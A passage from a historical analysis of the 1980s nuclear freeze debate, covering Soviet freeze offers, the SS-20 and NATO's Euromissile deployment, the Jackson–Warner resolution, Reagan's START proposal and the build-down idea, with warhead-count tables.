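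The House of Representatives accepted the objection in May 1983 in a freeze resolution that covered "all air defense systems designed to stop nuclear bombers" and systems that would threaten "the viability of sea-based nuclear deterrent forces". If both governments had agreed to these terms, the objection that a freeze left defences unfrozen would no longer have applied. Critics replied that the addition would make a freeze much harder to negotiate and verify. The difficulty is real, because a fighter that can shoot down a nuclear bomber can also shoot down a conventional one, and a submarine that hunts missile submarines can hunt other ships. Negotiators would have had to restrict ordinary naval and air forces or find a way to tell the two roles apart.

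### Allies, conservatives and critics who saw parity

Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, made a narrower claim than Reagan's. Asked in Parliament on 1 July 1982 to support a mutual freeze, she answered that it would "simply consolidate the existing Soviet advantage in intermediate range nuclear forces" and reduce the Russians' incentive to negotiate (Hansard, 1982). Critics counted about 600 Soviet missiles of this kind that could strike American allies, and no comparable American missiles. The lock-in charge was therefore easiest to defend in Europe. Freeze supporters mostly questioned the importance of this imbalance, arguing that Europe's security depended on the overall balance between the superpowers and that a freeze would preserve it.

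Senator Henry Jackson, a Washington Democrat who wanted reductions before any freeze, also cited the danger to Europe. "If you freeze first, Western Europe is left naked," he argued. His objection depends on a Soviet lead in one class of weapon, not on overall Soviet superiority. However, the resolution he sponsored with the Republican John Warner described the existing nuclear imbalance as destabilizing.

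Some opponents of the freeze rejected the claim of American inferiority and accepted that the two sides were at parity. They shared Joseph Nye's worry that a freeze would keep dangerous weapons in service on both sides, an objection consistent with everything Forsberg said about the balance.

American conservatives generally used the president's version of the argument. In September 1982, a citizens' committee fighting a freeze referendum in Wisconsin warned in a statement kept at the Reagan Library that a freeze would "lock the U.S. into its present position of strategic nuclear inferiority" and encourage blackmail. In the Heritage Foundation's *A Freeze Makes No Sense* (July 1982), Barlow emphasized heavy missiles. He argued that the Soviet Union would have little reason to negotiate them away if a freeze had already secured its lead in them.

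Phyllis Schlafly, a conservative campaigner, offered the White House an alliance against the freeze. In *Nuclear Freeze Rehash of Rather Red Than Dead*, she claimed that the United States had frozen its own forces from 1961 to 1981, when it still had 1,054 ICBMs and 41 missile submarines, and that the Soviet Union had responded by building faster. Her totals count launchers. In those years the United States put multiple warheads on many of its missiles, so it was still adding weapons. The Soviet Union had also not agreed to stop anything, so her example is evidence against unilateral restraint, which Forsberg was not proposing.

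Polls indicated that if Reagan could convince the public that the Soviet Union was ahead, he could turn most people against the freeze even if they still liked the idea. On The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Freeze Issue* (1982), broadcast the week before the November elections, Andrew Kohut of the Gallup Organization described the same split as the *New York Times*/CBS poll. Most people liked a mutual freeze, but 61 per cent opposed one that left the Soviet Union with a nuclear advantage.

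In *A Force to be Reckoned With*, the historian Maar quotes an April 1982 memo in which Reagan's national security adviser, William Clark, called the freeze perhaps the administration's "most important national security opportunity and challenge". By late May the White House had an anti-freeze group, led by David Gergen and Robert McFarlane. One aide wanted to adopt the word "freeze" to win over part of the movement. Another, Red Cavaney, advised against deriding freeze supporters whose reasons might be moral.

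### The charge that foreign agents helped start the movement

That autumn Reagan questioned the movement's origins, saying on 4 October that it was inspired by "some who want the weakening of America" and who were manipulating honest people. When a reporter asked for evidence at a news conference on 11 November, Reagan said there was plenty and that foreign agents had been sent to "help instigate" the movement, particularly its big demonstrations. But he called the overwhelming majority of its members sincere. According to a news story in the Reagan Library's *Active Measures and Nuclear Freeze* (1982), he had made a similar charge against the European marches in late 1981, saying the World Peace Council sponsored them and was "bought and paid for" by the Soviet Union.

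When asked to support the November claim, the White House produced a list of published material. The claim apparently came from a *Reader's Digest* article, according to an Associated Press story in The Michigan Daily, *Reader's Digest source of Reagan claim* (1982). Forsberg answered the article in The Christian Science Monitor's *Reagan's remarks and a rebuttal*, saying it made only three specific allegations against the campaign.

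The article noted that the campaign held its founding conference in March 1981, a month after Brezhnev spoke of a freeze. But Forsberg had published her proposal ten months before his speech. The article also named two Soviet guests at the conference. Forsberg replied that the organisers had invited them to explain publicly how Moscow might respond, and that the guests were unenthusiastic and urged the United States to ratify SALT II. The article also reported that Terry Provance of the American Friends Service Committee had attended the first meeting of the US Peace Council, a pro-Soviet group. According to Forsberg, he stayed two hours to make sure his organisation was not involved.

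The House intelligence committee had better evidence. It held closed hearings in July 1982 on Soviet "active measures" (covert propaganda and political influence) and released most of the testimony in November. Clark sent Reagan extracts on 8 January 1983 as direct support for his statement. The memo is in the Reagan Library's *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze* (1982). Edward O'Malley, the FBI's assistant director for intelligence, had testified that the KGB secretly passed money to the American Communist Party and that its officers asked contacts in the peace movement to report on meetings, help plan demonstrations and hand out leaflets. Communist Party members and the US Peace Council had been active in planning the New York rally of 12 June.

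O'Malley also estimated that about 500,000 people attended the rally and said, "I would not attribute the large turnout" to any of these groups. His testimony supports the claim that Soviet officials tried to influence the movement and that pro-Soviet organisations helped plan its largest demonstration, but not that they created the movement or kept it going. In March 1983 the FBI reported that it did not believe the Soviets directly controlled or manipulated the freeze campaign.

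In his November answer, Reagan also linked the charge to the lock-in argument, saying that the Soviet Union saw an advantage in a freeze movement "since they are out ahead". But Soviet interest in the movement cannot show that the Soviets were ahead, because a government that thought the two arsenals equal and feared the next generation of American missiles would also have wanted a freeze.

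## The Soviet freeze offers and the missiles in Europe

Between February 1981 and April 1985 the Soviet leadership made five freeze offers of its own. Three of them dealt mainly with the Euromissiles, the intermediate-range nuclear weapons based in Europe or aimed at it. The Soviet Union had already deployed hundreds of new such missiles, while the United States deployed none until November 1983, so a freeze before then would have held the new American missiles at zero. Soviet leaders denied that this would lock in an advantage. They said the two sides in Europe were equal if you counted every Western weapon that could reach the Soviet Union.

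### The SS-20 and NATO's decision of 1979

The Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20 in March 1976. According to *The Euromissile Showdown* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2020), the missile could hit any point in Western Europe from Soviet territory. Its range was 5,000 kilometres, just under the 5,500 that would have brought it within the SALT limits. It replaced the SS-4 and SS-5, inaccurate liquid-fuelled missiles with one warhead each. The SS-20 carried three warheads that could hit separate targets. Its wheeled launcher made it easy to hide, and its crews had extra missiles for reloading. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, a future chief of the Soviet general staff, had advised against deploying it, and Mikhail Gorbachev later called the decision "an unforgivable adventure".

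NATO had no comparable missile. It had relied on American strategic weapons to deter an attack on Western Europe, and West European governments were no longer sure that the United States would use them in reply to a limited strike. Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, raised the problem in a speech in October 1977. According to *Research and Analytical Evaluation of the Soviet Union and Modernization of Nuclear* (Rothenberg, 1982), he argued that imbalances in Europe mattered more now that the superpowers had reached a strategic standoff, which SALT II was about to confirm. A Soviet lead in Europe had mattered less while the United States was clearly ahead in strategic weapons. Schmidt thought overall parity left Europe more exposed, while freeze supporters later argued that it protected Europe.

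On 12 December 1979 NATO's ministers adopted the "dual-track" decision. They would seek an agreement with Moscow, and if talks failed the United States would begin deploying 572 single-warhead missiles in December 1983, made up of 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles. The United States would also withdraw 1,000 of the tactical nuclear warheads it already had in Europe. The Pershing II could hit targets in the Soviet Union six to eight minutes after launch, but with a range of 1,770 kilometres it had to be based in West Germany. The cruise missile flew much more slowly, entered hostile territory at about 50 feet to avoid radar, and could reach the Soviet Union from Britain.

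Before the ministers voted, Brezhnev had offered to stop at 120 SS-20s if NATO rejected the American missiles. For almost two years after the vote, the Soviet government refused to discuss these weapons unless NATO revoked its decision.

### A moratorium for Europe, February 1981

Brezhnev made the first Soviet freeze offer of the Reagan years at the Communist Party congress in February 1981, and a Soviet diplomat delivered a letter with the terms to the State Department on 6 March. *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Reagan* proposed freezing medium-range nuclear weapons in Europe "both quantitatively and qualitatively". The freeze would cover the weapons of the Soviet Union and the NATO countries, including American "forward-based" weapons, chiefly nuclear-capable aircraft stationed within reach of Soviet territory. It would begin when negotiations opened and last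 until the two sides signed a treaty. During that time, both would stop "all preparations" for deploying more weapons, including the Pershing II and the cruise missile.

A freeze on quality as well as numbers would have stopped the Soviet Union from replacing its old SS-4s and SS-5s in Europe with SS-20s. But the SS-20s already in place would have stayed, and NATO would have had to suspend its whole programme for as long as the talks lasted. Since the freeze would have ended only with a treaty, a Soviet government that was content with the result could have prolonged it by not signing one.

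The same letter offered a partial freeze on submarines. The two countries would limit the deployment of the American Ohio class and similar Soviet boats, and could agree not to modernize the ballistic missiles they carried or create new missiles for them. The missile agreement would have stopped the Trident II eight years before its expected arrival.

### 16 March 1982 in numbers

Brezhnev changed the terms a year later, in a speech to Soviet trade-union leaders. The Soviet Union would now stop deploying SS-20s in its European territory without waiting for a joint agreement. But the halt would last only while the United States made no "practical preparations" to deploy the Pershing II and cruise missiles, according to NZPA-Reuter's *West sees Soviet missile freeze as propaganda ploy*. If NATO went ahead, Brezhnev threatened to put similar weapons within range of American territory.

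The White House answered on 16 March that the offer was "neither unilateral, nor a moratorium" (Reagan Library, 1982). It objected that the offer depended on NATO giving up its plans, and that it applied only west of the Ural mountains, so the Soviet Union could go on deploying SS-20s to the east. The geography supports the second objection. An SS-20 in the Urals could reach London with range to spare, and Soviet crews could have moved missiles stationed deeper in Asia to within range of Europe.

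The U.S. government counted 300 SS-20s with 900 warheads across the whole Soviet Union that day. The table compares them with the new American missiles. Its second row assumes that the Soviet Union kept adding about one missile a week, the rate the State Department had reported in February, and sent every new one east of the Urals.

| | SS-20 warheads | Warheads on new US missiles in Europe |
|---|---|---|
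| On 16 March 1982 | 900 | 0 |
| December 1983, under Brezhnev's terms | about 1,170 | 0 |
| NATO's plan complete, no further SS-20s | 900 | 572 |
| What happened, by early 1985 | 1,242 | about 110 |

The Soviet halt would have stayed in force only if NATO stopped preparing its bases, 21 months before the first missiles were due. Edwin Meese, a White House counsellor, said the offer was like a football team leading 50 to nothing two-thirds of the way through the game and wanting to freeze the score. The comparison was fair if only the new missiles are counted.

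The table understates the Soviet lead by leaving out the SS-4s and SS-5s. If the critics' figure of about 600 Soviet missiles included all 300 SS-20s, the older types would have added roughly 300 warheads. The table also overstates the lead, because it counts SS-20s that were based in Asia and faced China or Japan. In 1985 NATO officials said that two-thirds of the SS-20s were aimed at Europe. If the share was the same in 1982, about 600 SS-20 warheads faced Europe, and NATO's 572 would nearly have matched them.

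It is also unclear whether the Soviet Union was giving up anything. The Press' *SS20 spread ‘halted’* (1982) reported that Leonid Zamyatin, a spokesman for the party's Central Committee, told a seminar in West Germany on 3 March that Moscow had put no SS-20s on European soil since Brezhnev visited Bonn in November 1981. He was denying Weinberger's claim that the Soviet Union was deploying a new one every five days. The State Department had said in February that it saw no sign of a halt. Both governments could have been right, because the Americans counted missiles throughout the Soviet Union and Zamyatin spoke only of Europe. But if Zamyatin was telling the truth, the freeze Brezhnev offered NATO in March had already been in place for four months. The White House claimed that the Soviet Union had prepared sites for more SS-20s on both sides of the Urals.

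Brezhnev made two further proposals in the speech, which the White House also rejected. One would have restricted where missile submarines could operate. The White House replied that American submarines were safe because they could spread over large areas of ocean, and that Moscow had made American silos vulnerable and now wanted to do the same to the submarines. The other would have banned long-range cruise missiles on land and at sea. The White House pointed out that the ban would not cover the hundreds of shorter-range cruise missiles on Soviet warships.

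Officials in London and Bonn also reacted coolly to the Soviet offer. An IISS analyst was more charitable, telling Reuter that it had some propaganda content but might also be an attempt to speed up the Geneva talks. "They have an awful lot to lose," he said of the Soviet leaders.

The number of SS-20s kept rising. The Los Angeles Times article *Gorbachev Agrees to Summit Talks* gives 378 for 1 June 1984 and, citing NATO officials, 414 for April 1985. Up to June 1984 the Soviets added an average of about two missiles every three weeks, slower than the weekly rate the State Department had reported. In the three years after Brezhnev announced a halt, the force grew by 114 missiles, or 342 warheads. This growth does not prove that he broke his word, because his terms allowed deployments in the east and the moratorium's condition was no longer met once NATO continued its preparations.

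### How Moscow counted

Soviet leaders did not accept the count of 900 to nothing. On 30 June 1981 Brezhnev explained their view in Moscow to Willy Brandt, the former West German chancellor, who still led the Social Democratic Party. According to a German note of the meeting, in the Wilson Center collection, he conceded that the SS-20 was better than the missiles it replaced. But he insisted that its job was still to counter NATO's nuclear weapons, and that the Soviet Union withdrew an old missile for each new one. Counting the American forward-based systems and the British and French forces, he said, each side had about 1,000 launchers and aircraft, and the West led by 1.5 to 1 in warheads. He warned that NATO's new missiles would double the West's advantage and that "countermeasures" would follow.

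Brezhnev gave more exact figures in a letter to Brandt of 22 February 1982, three weeks before the moratorium speech. He wrote that NATO had 986 systems, more than 160 of them ballistic missiles. Under the American "zero option", the Soviet Union would scrap all its SS-4s, SS-5s and SS-20s, and NATO would cancel its 572 missiles. Brezhnev called this "a mockery of reason" because NATO would not have to destroy a single missile or aircraft. He said the West would end up with more than twice as many launchers and three times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. He also asked why nobody had complained of an imbalance when the Soviet Union had a much larger number of SS-4s and SS-5s.

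Each government could therefore show that the other side would have the advantage once NATO completed its planned deployment. By the American count, the Soviet Union would still have had 1.6 times as many warheads on new missiles. By the Soviet count, the deployment would have raised the Western total from 986 to 1,558 launchers, 1.6 times the Soviet total.

The Soviet claim of parity depended mostly on which aircraft were counted. Of NATO's 986 systems, more than 160 were missiles, and almost all of the other 820 or so were aircraft. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Moscow wanted to include several hundred American F-4, A-6 and A-7 fighter-bombers but not 2,700 Soviet Su-17, Su-24 and MiG-27 type aircraft. Including those would have raised the Soviet total to about 3,700, though NATO's total would also have risen if its other aircraft of the same kind were counted. NATO's existing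 weapons in Europe could not easily reach the Soviet Union, according to the magazine.

The British and French missiles are the stronger part of Moscow's case. They were mostly on submarines, they belonged to members of the Atlantic alliance, and in a war they could have hit the Soviet Union regardless of who commanded them. Brandt accepted that the Soviet Union should count them. President François Mitterrand refused to include France's forces in the negotiations because they were only slightly larger than deterrence required. But he told Brandt in September 1981 that Moscow could legitimately have something to balance them. Even so, counting these roughly 160 missiles would not have brought the Western total up to the Soviet Union's 600.

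Brezhnev's appeal to the old missiles is also weaker than he suggested. Replacing one SS-4 with one SS-20 kept the number of missiles the same but tripled the warheads, and the new missiles were more accurate and much harder to destroy. Schmidt had given a reason why the same Soviet lead could matter more in 1979 than in 1965.

Mitterrand opposed moratoria for a different reason. He thought that 150 SS-20s were enough "to destroy everything", so stopping the deployment would not reduce the danger. American freeze supporters used a similar overkill argument to show that a Soviet lead was harmless. Mitterrand concluded instead that only removing the missiles would help, and he wanted negotiations to eliminate the SS-20.

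In the same letter to Brandt, Brezhnev offered to cut each side's medium-range weapons from 1,000 to 300, or to remove all nuclear weapons from Europe, provided both sides kept to "parity and equal security". By the Soviet count, British and French missiles would have used up more than half of the West's 300, leaving fewer than 140 for all American, British and French aircraft and any new American missiles.

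### Whose territory counted

Brezhnev's second argument did not depend on totals. An SS-20 could not reach the United States, but a Pershing II in West Germany could reach the Soviet Union. He told Brandt that the new missiles were aimed at Soviet strategic forces and were therefore "a qualitative change" rather than an answer to the SS-20.

Vadim Zagladin, a Central Committee official, told an Italian newspaper in March 1983 that if the Americans deployed 30 or 40 Pershings instead of 108, "it would be the same for the USSR", and Moscow would still have to take countermeasures. A declassified American paper in the Reagan Library's *Propaganda, Communication, Media, etc* quotes the interview as evidence that Moscow wanted to stop the deployment altogether, not reduce it. By the Soviet government's figures, 30 more missiles would have brought the Western total to 1,016, against about 1,000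 for the USSR, which would have left the two sides roughly equal. So either Zagladin was not much concerned with parity, or he was objecting to the type of missile and its location.

Moscow had long protested each time NATO considered placing nuclear weapons on its members' territory, especially weapons that could reach Soviet soil or fall under German control. Rothenberg, whose study for the US Defense Nuclear Agency drew mainly on published Soviet sources, traced such campaigns back to 1957, when NATO decided to place tactical nuclear weapons in Europe. In 1977 and 1978 Moscow campaigned against the neutron bomb, an American warhead designed to kill mainly by radiation. President Carter put off producing it, and Rothenberg believed this convinced Moscow that it could influence Western decisions on weapons.

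Rothenberg saw this as an effort to weaken NATO, but the same history is also consistent with Soviet fear of a short-warning attack on command posts and silos. Soviet leaders could have had both motives, since anyone in Moscow who thought the Pershing II dangerous had good reason to exploit West European opposition to it.

Fear of the new American missiles gave Moscow a good reason to want a freeze, but it did not make the freeze equal for NATO. Soviet negotiators judged the balance by which weapons could strike each superpower's homeland. By that test, the SS-20 did not threaten the United States, while the new American missiles could hit the Soviet Union from Europe, and Moscow had no equivalent. But a European freeze would have kept those missiles out while leaving in place the SS-20s that already threatened West Europeans.

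The American paper, which appears to date from the spring of 1983, also predicted that Moscow would press for a short postponement to turn it into a freeze. Once NATO postponed, its officials thought, it would never find the political will to start again. A temporary freeze can be as good as a permanent one for the side that has finished deploying, because the other side can leave it only by restarting a contested programme. That danger was greater for NATO than for the Soviet Union because NATO needed the consent of several elected governments.

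### The freeze offers widen, 1982 to 1983

On 18 May 1982 Brezhnev extended the offer to strategic weapons, where the two sides' numbers were much closer than in Europe.

However, it left unclear which missiles in Europe counted as strategic. SALT did not count the SS-20 as a strategic weapon, but in his letter to Reagan, Brezhnev had called NATO's planned weapons "ground-based strategic cruise missiles". If Soviet negotiators had used the same label in START, a freeze on strategic arms would have blocked the American cruise missiles while allowing the Soviet Union to deploy more SS-20s. Brezhnev may not have intended this, but the two sides would have had to agree on a definition before anyone could tell whom the freeze favoured.

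Brezhnev died in November 1982, and Yuri Andropov succeeded him. The minutes of a Politburo meeting on 31 May 1983, also in the Wilson Center collection, show how the Politburo discussed such proposals in private. Its members had just learned that the seven leading industrial democracies, meeting at Williamsburg in Virginia, had backed the American deployment. Andropov suggested merging the talks on European and strategic weapons and inviting Britain and France. Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, was sure that both would refuse but thought Moscow should invite them anyway. Ustinov, the defence minister, suggested offering a 50 per cent cut that included British and French weapons. When a colleague objected that those countries would never agree, Ustinov replied that the proposal would then "sound all over the world". He also said that "all the missiles, that we planned to install, should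 be installed."

The minutes are a translated rough draft, and they discuss proposals for merged talks and cuts, not a freeze. They are still good evidence that Soviet leaders valued an offer partly for its effect on Western opinion and did not expect it to slow their own programme. The minutes also show real alarm. Andropov spoke of an "anti-soviet coalition" forming in the West, and nobody at the meeting treated the American missiles as a minor matter.

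Andropov's government restated the freeze in its widest form on 4 October 1983, in Gromyko's speech to the UN General Assembly. It proposed that the nuclear powers, under effective verification, stop building up any part of their arsenals. They would also renounce new types of weapon, halt all tests of nuclear weapons and new delivery vehicles, and stop producing fissile material for arms. The United States and the Soviet Union could begin on their own as an example to the others. According to the National Academies, someone else had to read the speech because the authorities had not let Gromyko's plane land in New York. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner a month earlier, and the proposal got little attention in the United States.

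These terms were very close to Forsberg's. For Europe, though, the date of a freeze mattered as much as its scope. The first American cruise missiles reached Greenham Common in England on 14 November 1983, and the first Pershing IIs reached Mutlangen in West Germany on 26 November. A comprehensive freeze that began on the day of the speech would have left more than 300 SS-20s in place with no American missiles to counter them. After the first deliveries, the Soviet delegation walked out of the INF talks.

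The General Assembly adopted the Soviet resolution on 15 December by 108 votes to 18, with 20 abstentions, according to the United Nations table of that year's resolutions. Hansard (1984) gives the same figures, names the Soviet Union as the sponsor and records that Britain voted against. The National Academies' account lists the United States among the opponents, but its count of 19 opposed and 17 abstaining must be wrong or refer to another vote.

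The Assembly passed two other freeze resolutions the same day, one introduced by India and the other by Mexico (United Nations, 1984). India's passed by 124 votes to 15 with 7 abstentions, and Mexico's by 124 to 13 with 8. Each received sixteen more votes in favor than the Soviet resolution. Some governments may have preferred the wording, but some probably liked a freeze better when Moscow was not its sponsor. The Mexican text set an initial term of five years, which the two powers could extend if the other nuclear states joined, and asked Washington and Moscow to report before the next session on what they had done (United Nations, 2025). None of the three resolutions bound either superpower.

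### Gorbachev's halt, April 1985

Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985, and on 7 April he announced in a *Pravda* interview that the Soviet Union was halting the deployment of its intermediate-range missiles until November. Whether the halt continued after that would depend on whether the United States stopped too. Unlike Brezhnev's 1982 halt, which was conditional from the start, this one required nothing of NATO for seven months. Gorbachev also suspended the "reply measures" that Moscow had begun in Europe after the American missiles arrived, and he renewed the proposal to freeze strategic weapons, this time for as long as the new Geneva talks lasted. He argued that a government negotiating reductions "should at least refrain from increasing" its weapons in the meantime.

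The United States had deployed about 110 missiles of its own by the end of 1984, so a mutual halt would have stopped NATO at roughly a fifth of its planned 572, while the Soviet Union had 414 SS-20s. A Western diplomat in Moscow told the Los Angeles Times that nobody could verify precisely whether Soviet deployment had stopped, or tell whether the halt applied to missiles or to warheads.

The Netherlands also had a November deadline, for deciding whether to accept 48 cruise missiles. Its government had said it would take them if the Soviet Union had more than the 378 SS-20s it had on 1 June 1984. By NATO's count, the halt Gorbachev offered in April 1985 came too late to keep the cruise missiles out, because the Soviet Union would also have had to withdraw 36 missiles.

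In 1979 Moscow offered to stop at 120 SS-20s. It had 300 when Brezhnev announced his moratorium in 1982 and 414 when Gorbachev announced his. If NATO had accepted the first offer and Moscow had kept to it, NATO would have faced 360 SS-20 warheads instead of 1,242. But NATO would also have had no missiles of its own to trade for the SS-20s, which is the trade Washington and Moscow made in the INF Treaty of 1987.

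## Cutting first, or cutting while modernizing: Jackson–Warner and the build-down

Two proposals in Congress responded to the public's wish to stop the arms race but would have let the United States deploy new weapons that an immediate freeze would have blocked. In March 1982 Senators Henry Jackson and John Warner proposed a freeze that would begin only after the United States and the Soviet Union had cut their forces. In 1983 Senators William Cohen, Sam Nunn and Charles Percy proposed the build-down, under which both sides could keep deploying new warheads if they retired two old ones for each new one. The Reagan administration backed the Jackson–Warner proposal from the start and accepted the build-down under pressure from Congress.

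### A freeze after the cuts

Kennedy and Hatfield wanted a freeze followed by reductions, while Jackson and Warner wanted reductions followed by a long-term, mutual and verifiable freeze at "equal and sharply reduced" levels. Lowenthal and Freedman trace the difference to a disagreement about the facts. Supporters of Kennedy–Hatfield thought the two sides were at rough parity, so they should freeze immediately. Supporters of Jackson–Warner thought the Soviet Union held advantages in key areas that had to be eliminated before a freeze. A freeze that began with equal forces would not make any advantage permanent.

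According to Time, the White House helped draft the Jackson–Warner resolution. Reagan endorsed it at his news conference of 31 March, and it soon had 61 Senate sponsors, compared with 20 for the immediate freeze. A senator could sign it and still vote for every weapon in Reagan's programme. In July the president backed a similar House resolution from Congressmen Broomfield, Carney and Stratton, arguing in a statement that it would show Moscow that the country was united behind substantial reductions (Reagan Library, 1982).

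The change of order mattered because the resolution did not restrain new weapons until the two governments had agreed on cuts. The United States could deploy its missiles in Europe and continue with the MX and the new bombers for as long as the talks lasted. Critics replied that the Soviet Union could also keep building, and that reductions would become harder as both forces grew. The Soviet SS-20 force did keep growing, and a reduce-first freeze would not have stopped it. Time reported that the Joint Chiefs of Staff feared the Soviet Union could add ICBMs much faster than the United States could respond if the two sides stopped observing SALT II. Until the two sides agreed on cuts, a reduce-first policy therefore relied on SALT II, a treaty Reagan had rejected, to limit the Soviet force.

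Kennedy called the administration's position "voodoo arms control, which says you must have more in order to have less". The remark fits one contemporary reading of the Jackson–Warner resolution. The *New York Times*, in an article that the Congressional Research Service reprinted, reported that the freeze would wait until the United States had either caught up with the perceived Soviet lead or won Moscow's agreement to substantial cuts. Building to catch up would have made the two forces equal at a higher level, but the resolution required them to be equal at a lower one.

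Either government could also put off the freeze indefinitely by refusing the cuts that had to come first. The United States and the Soviet Union did not sign a treaty reducing strategic weapons until 1991. They also had to agree on what "equal" meant when the American force was based mainly at sea and the Soviet force mainly on land. Lowenthal and Freedman thought a freeze after reductions would have a better chance if both powers first accepted forces of more similar composition. That would have required the Soviet Union to rebuild much of its force.

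### What Reagan's START proposal asked of each side

Reagan proposed his own version of equal and reduced levels in a speech at Eureka College in Illinois on 9 May 1982. In the first phase, each side would cut to about 5,000 ballistic missile warheads on no more than 850 missiles, with at most 2,500 of the warheads on land. In the second phase, they would equalize throw-weight at or below the American level. The table lists the cuts Wrenn reports for each limit.

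| START limit, 1982 | Cut for the United States | Cut for the Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 missile warheads | 2,452 | 2,400 |
| 850 missiles | 746 | 1,498 |
| 2,500 warheads on land-based missiles | 0 | 3,000 |
| About 4 million lb of throw-weight | 0 | about 7 million lb |

Each side would have given up about a third of its missile warheads, but the limit on land-based warheads made the proposal lopsided. The United States was already below that limit, so it could have kept all its land-based warheads and taken its whole cut from submarines. The Soviet Union would have had to retire 3,000 land-based warheads, more than half of those it had. Because its total required cut was only 2,400, it could then have added 600 warheads at sea.

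The administration argued that the Soviet Union should give up more because it had more large, accurate ICBMs, which could destroy silos within minutes. By the same reasoning, the proposal left out bombers and set no special limit on submarine missiles. The Pentagon and the Joint Chiefs had wanted throw-weight to be the main measure from the beginning. Haig argued for starting with missiles and warheads, which Soviet negotiators knew from SALT. The two phases were a compromise between these positions.

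Critics in Washington doubted that Moscow would "trade the present for the future" by cutting existing forces to stop an American build-up that had hardly begun. The proposal would not even have stopped the build-up, which made their case stronger. The United States could have deployed the MX, Trident II and both new bombers, and met its quotas by retiring older weapons already due to leave service within several years. The administration replied that it was willing to discuss other systems and that Soviet negotiators could look after Soviet interests.

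The proposal also would not have met its own goal of closing the window of vulnerability, because a country that puts its remaining warheads on fewer, larger missiles gives an attacker fewer targets. Wrenn put the existing ratio at about four Soviet warheads for each American silo and reported that under START it could rise to six or even twelve. If the United States had put its 2,500 land-based warheads on ten-warhead missiles, for example, the Soviet Union would have had only 250 silos to attack and ten warheads available for each. The limit of 850 missiles pushed both countries in this direction, because 5,000 warheads on 850 missiles is an average of nearly six per missile.

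Brezhnev called the main points "absolutely unilateral". Before the talks broke for August, the Soviet delegation offered a common ceiling of 1,800 missiles and bombers, a fifth below the SALT II level. That would have cut the Soviet total by about 26 per cent and the American total by about 7 per cent. But the ceiling applied to launchers rather than warheads, and American officials later calculated that the detailed Soviet limits would have allowed the Soviet side more than 11,000 missile warheads, well above the number it had.

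The American position hardened at first. Time's *At the other Geneva arms talks, the U.S. digs in* describes the chief American negotiator, Edward Rowny, presenting a longer and stricter list of demands than the one he started with. The first substantial changes followed the report of the Scowcroft commission, a panel on strategic forces that Reagan had appointed. In April 1983 it recommended putting 100 MX missiles in existing Minuteman silos and designing a small missile with one warhead. The 850-missile limit would have discouraged that small missile, and on 8 June Reagan announced changes to the START position that drew on the commission's advice (Reagan Library, 1983). The United States relaxed the limit, combined the two phases into one and offered to cap heavy bombers at 400, with no more than 20 cruise missiles on each.

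### Two old warheads for one new

In the *Washington Post* of 3 January 1983, Cohen, a Maine Republican, had proposed that the two countries keep to SALT II levels and that each eliminate "two older, less stabilizing weapons" for every new one. On 29 April he, Nunn and Percy sent Reagan a more precise version. According to the State Department's summary, each country would retire two nuclear warheads for each new one it deployed, until both reached ceilings that the negotiators would set. The senators also wanted START rewritten along the commission's lines and immediate work on the single-warhead missile. According to the National Academies, the moderates behind the build-down considered START one-sided and the freeze deficient, and wanted a formula that would reduce forces without requiring Moscow to rebuild its own.

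For example, the 100 MX missiles, with ten warheads each, would have added 1,000 warheads to the American force. At two for one, the United States would have had to retire 2,000 old warheads, for a net cut of 1,000. If the same number of new warheads had gone on single-warhead missiles under a one-for-one rule, the total would not have changed, as the comparison below shows. The one-for-one column is only an illustration, since the senators' letter gave a single ratio for all warheads.

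| | 100 missiles with ten warheads, two for one | 1,000 missiles with one warhead, one for one |
|---|---|---|
| New warheads | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Old warheads retired | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Net change | −1,000 | 0 |
| Warheads an attacker needs, at two per silo | 200 | 2,000 |

The second column has no net cut, but an attacker would have to use two warheads to destroy one. In the first column, he would use two to destroy ten. The ratio varied to give builders a reason to choose small missiles, since they had to retire more old warheads for each new one on a ten-warhead missile.

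A flat two-for-one rule could have made the American land-based force easier to attack. Of its 1,052 missiles, 550 carried three warheads and the rest carried one. If the United States had offset the MX entirely from this force, it would have had to retire all 550 three-warhead missiles and another 350 single-warhead missiles. That would have left 252 missiles, including the MX, and an attacker could have covered every silo with about 500 warheads instead of 2,100. Retiring submarine warheads instead would have avoided this, but they were the weapons most likely to survive an attack.

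### The Pentagon's objection

The build-down offered an attractive reply to the lock-in charge: it let the side with older weapons replace them, which a freeze did not. But Lehman, in *Senator Cohen's Arms Control Proposal*, a memo from the Pentagon to the White House, argued that the rule penalized that side, because only a country that deployed new weapons had to retire anything. The United States needed to modernize, he wrote, while the Soviet Union, with its newer SS-17s, SS-18s and SS-19s, "could do quite nicely" with what it had.

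An attached paper calculated the effects of the two-for-one rule. By 1984 the United States planned to have 1,080 air-launched cruise missiles, which would require retiring 2,160 of the bomber force's 2,212 older bombs and short-range missiles. Six new Trident submarines would add 1,152 warheads and require removing 2,304, the number carried by 15 older Poseidon submarines. If Cohen had meant the rule to apply to missiles and bombers instead of warheads, the United States would have ended with 1,443 of them, while the Soviet Union could have stayed at about 2,400.

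These figures come from an office that opposed the idea, and they rest on the strict assumption that each part of the force would have to retire its own old warheads to make room for new ones. If the United States could instead have retired old warheads of any kind, adding about 3,230 new warheads on cruise missiles, Trident submarines and the MX would have produced a net cut of the same size. The American total would have fallen from the 9,300 warheads that IISS estimated for 1982 to roughly 6,100. The Pentagon paper also projected that the Soviet Union would add 980 warheads on Typhoon submarines by 1986. Retiring two old warheads for each of those would have cut the Soviet total from 7,300 to about 6,300. The United States would have gone from a lead in total warheads to near parity, with a much newer force than the Soviet Union's.

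That is far from the "near-disarmament" the paper warned of, though its point about timing was fair. The cuts would have come early and fallen on bombers and submarines while American silos were still exposed. The two-for-one rule also did not require the Soviet Union to give up any old warheads if it deployed no new ones.

### The guaranteed annual cut

In *NSC Meeting on Build Down*, in September 1983, Clark sent Reagan a paper by officials who saw no need for a fundamental change in START. They recommended a build-down anyway because key members of Congress wanted one in return for supporting the strategic programme, including the MX. To address the problem of Soviet inaction, they proposed dropping the link with modernization. Each side would retire about 5 per cent of its starting total every year, whether or not it deployed anything new.

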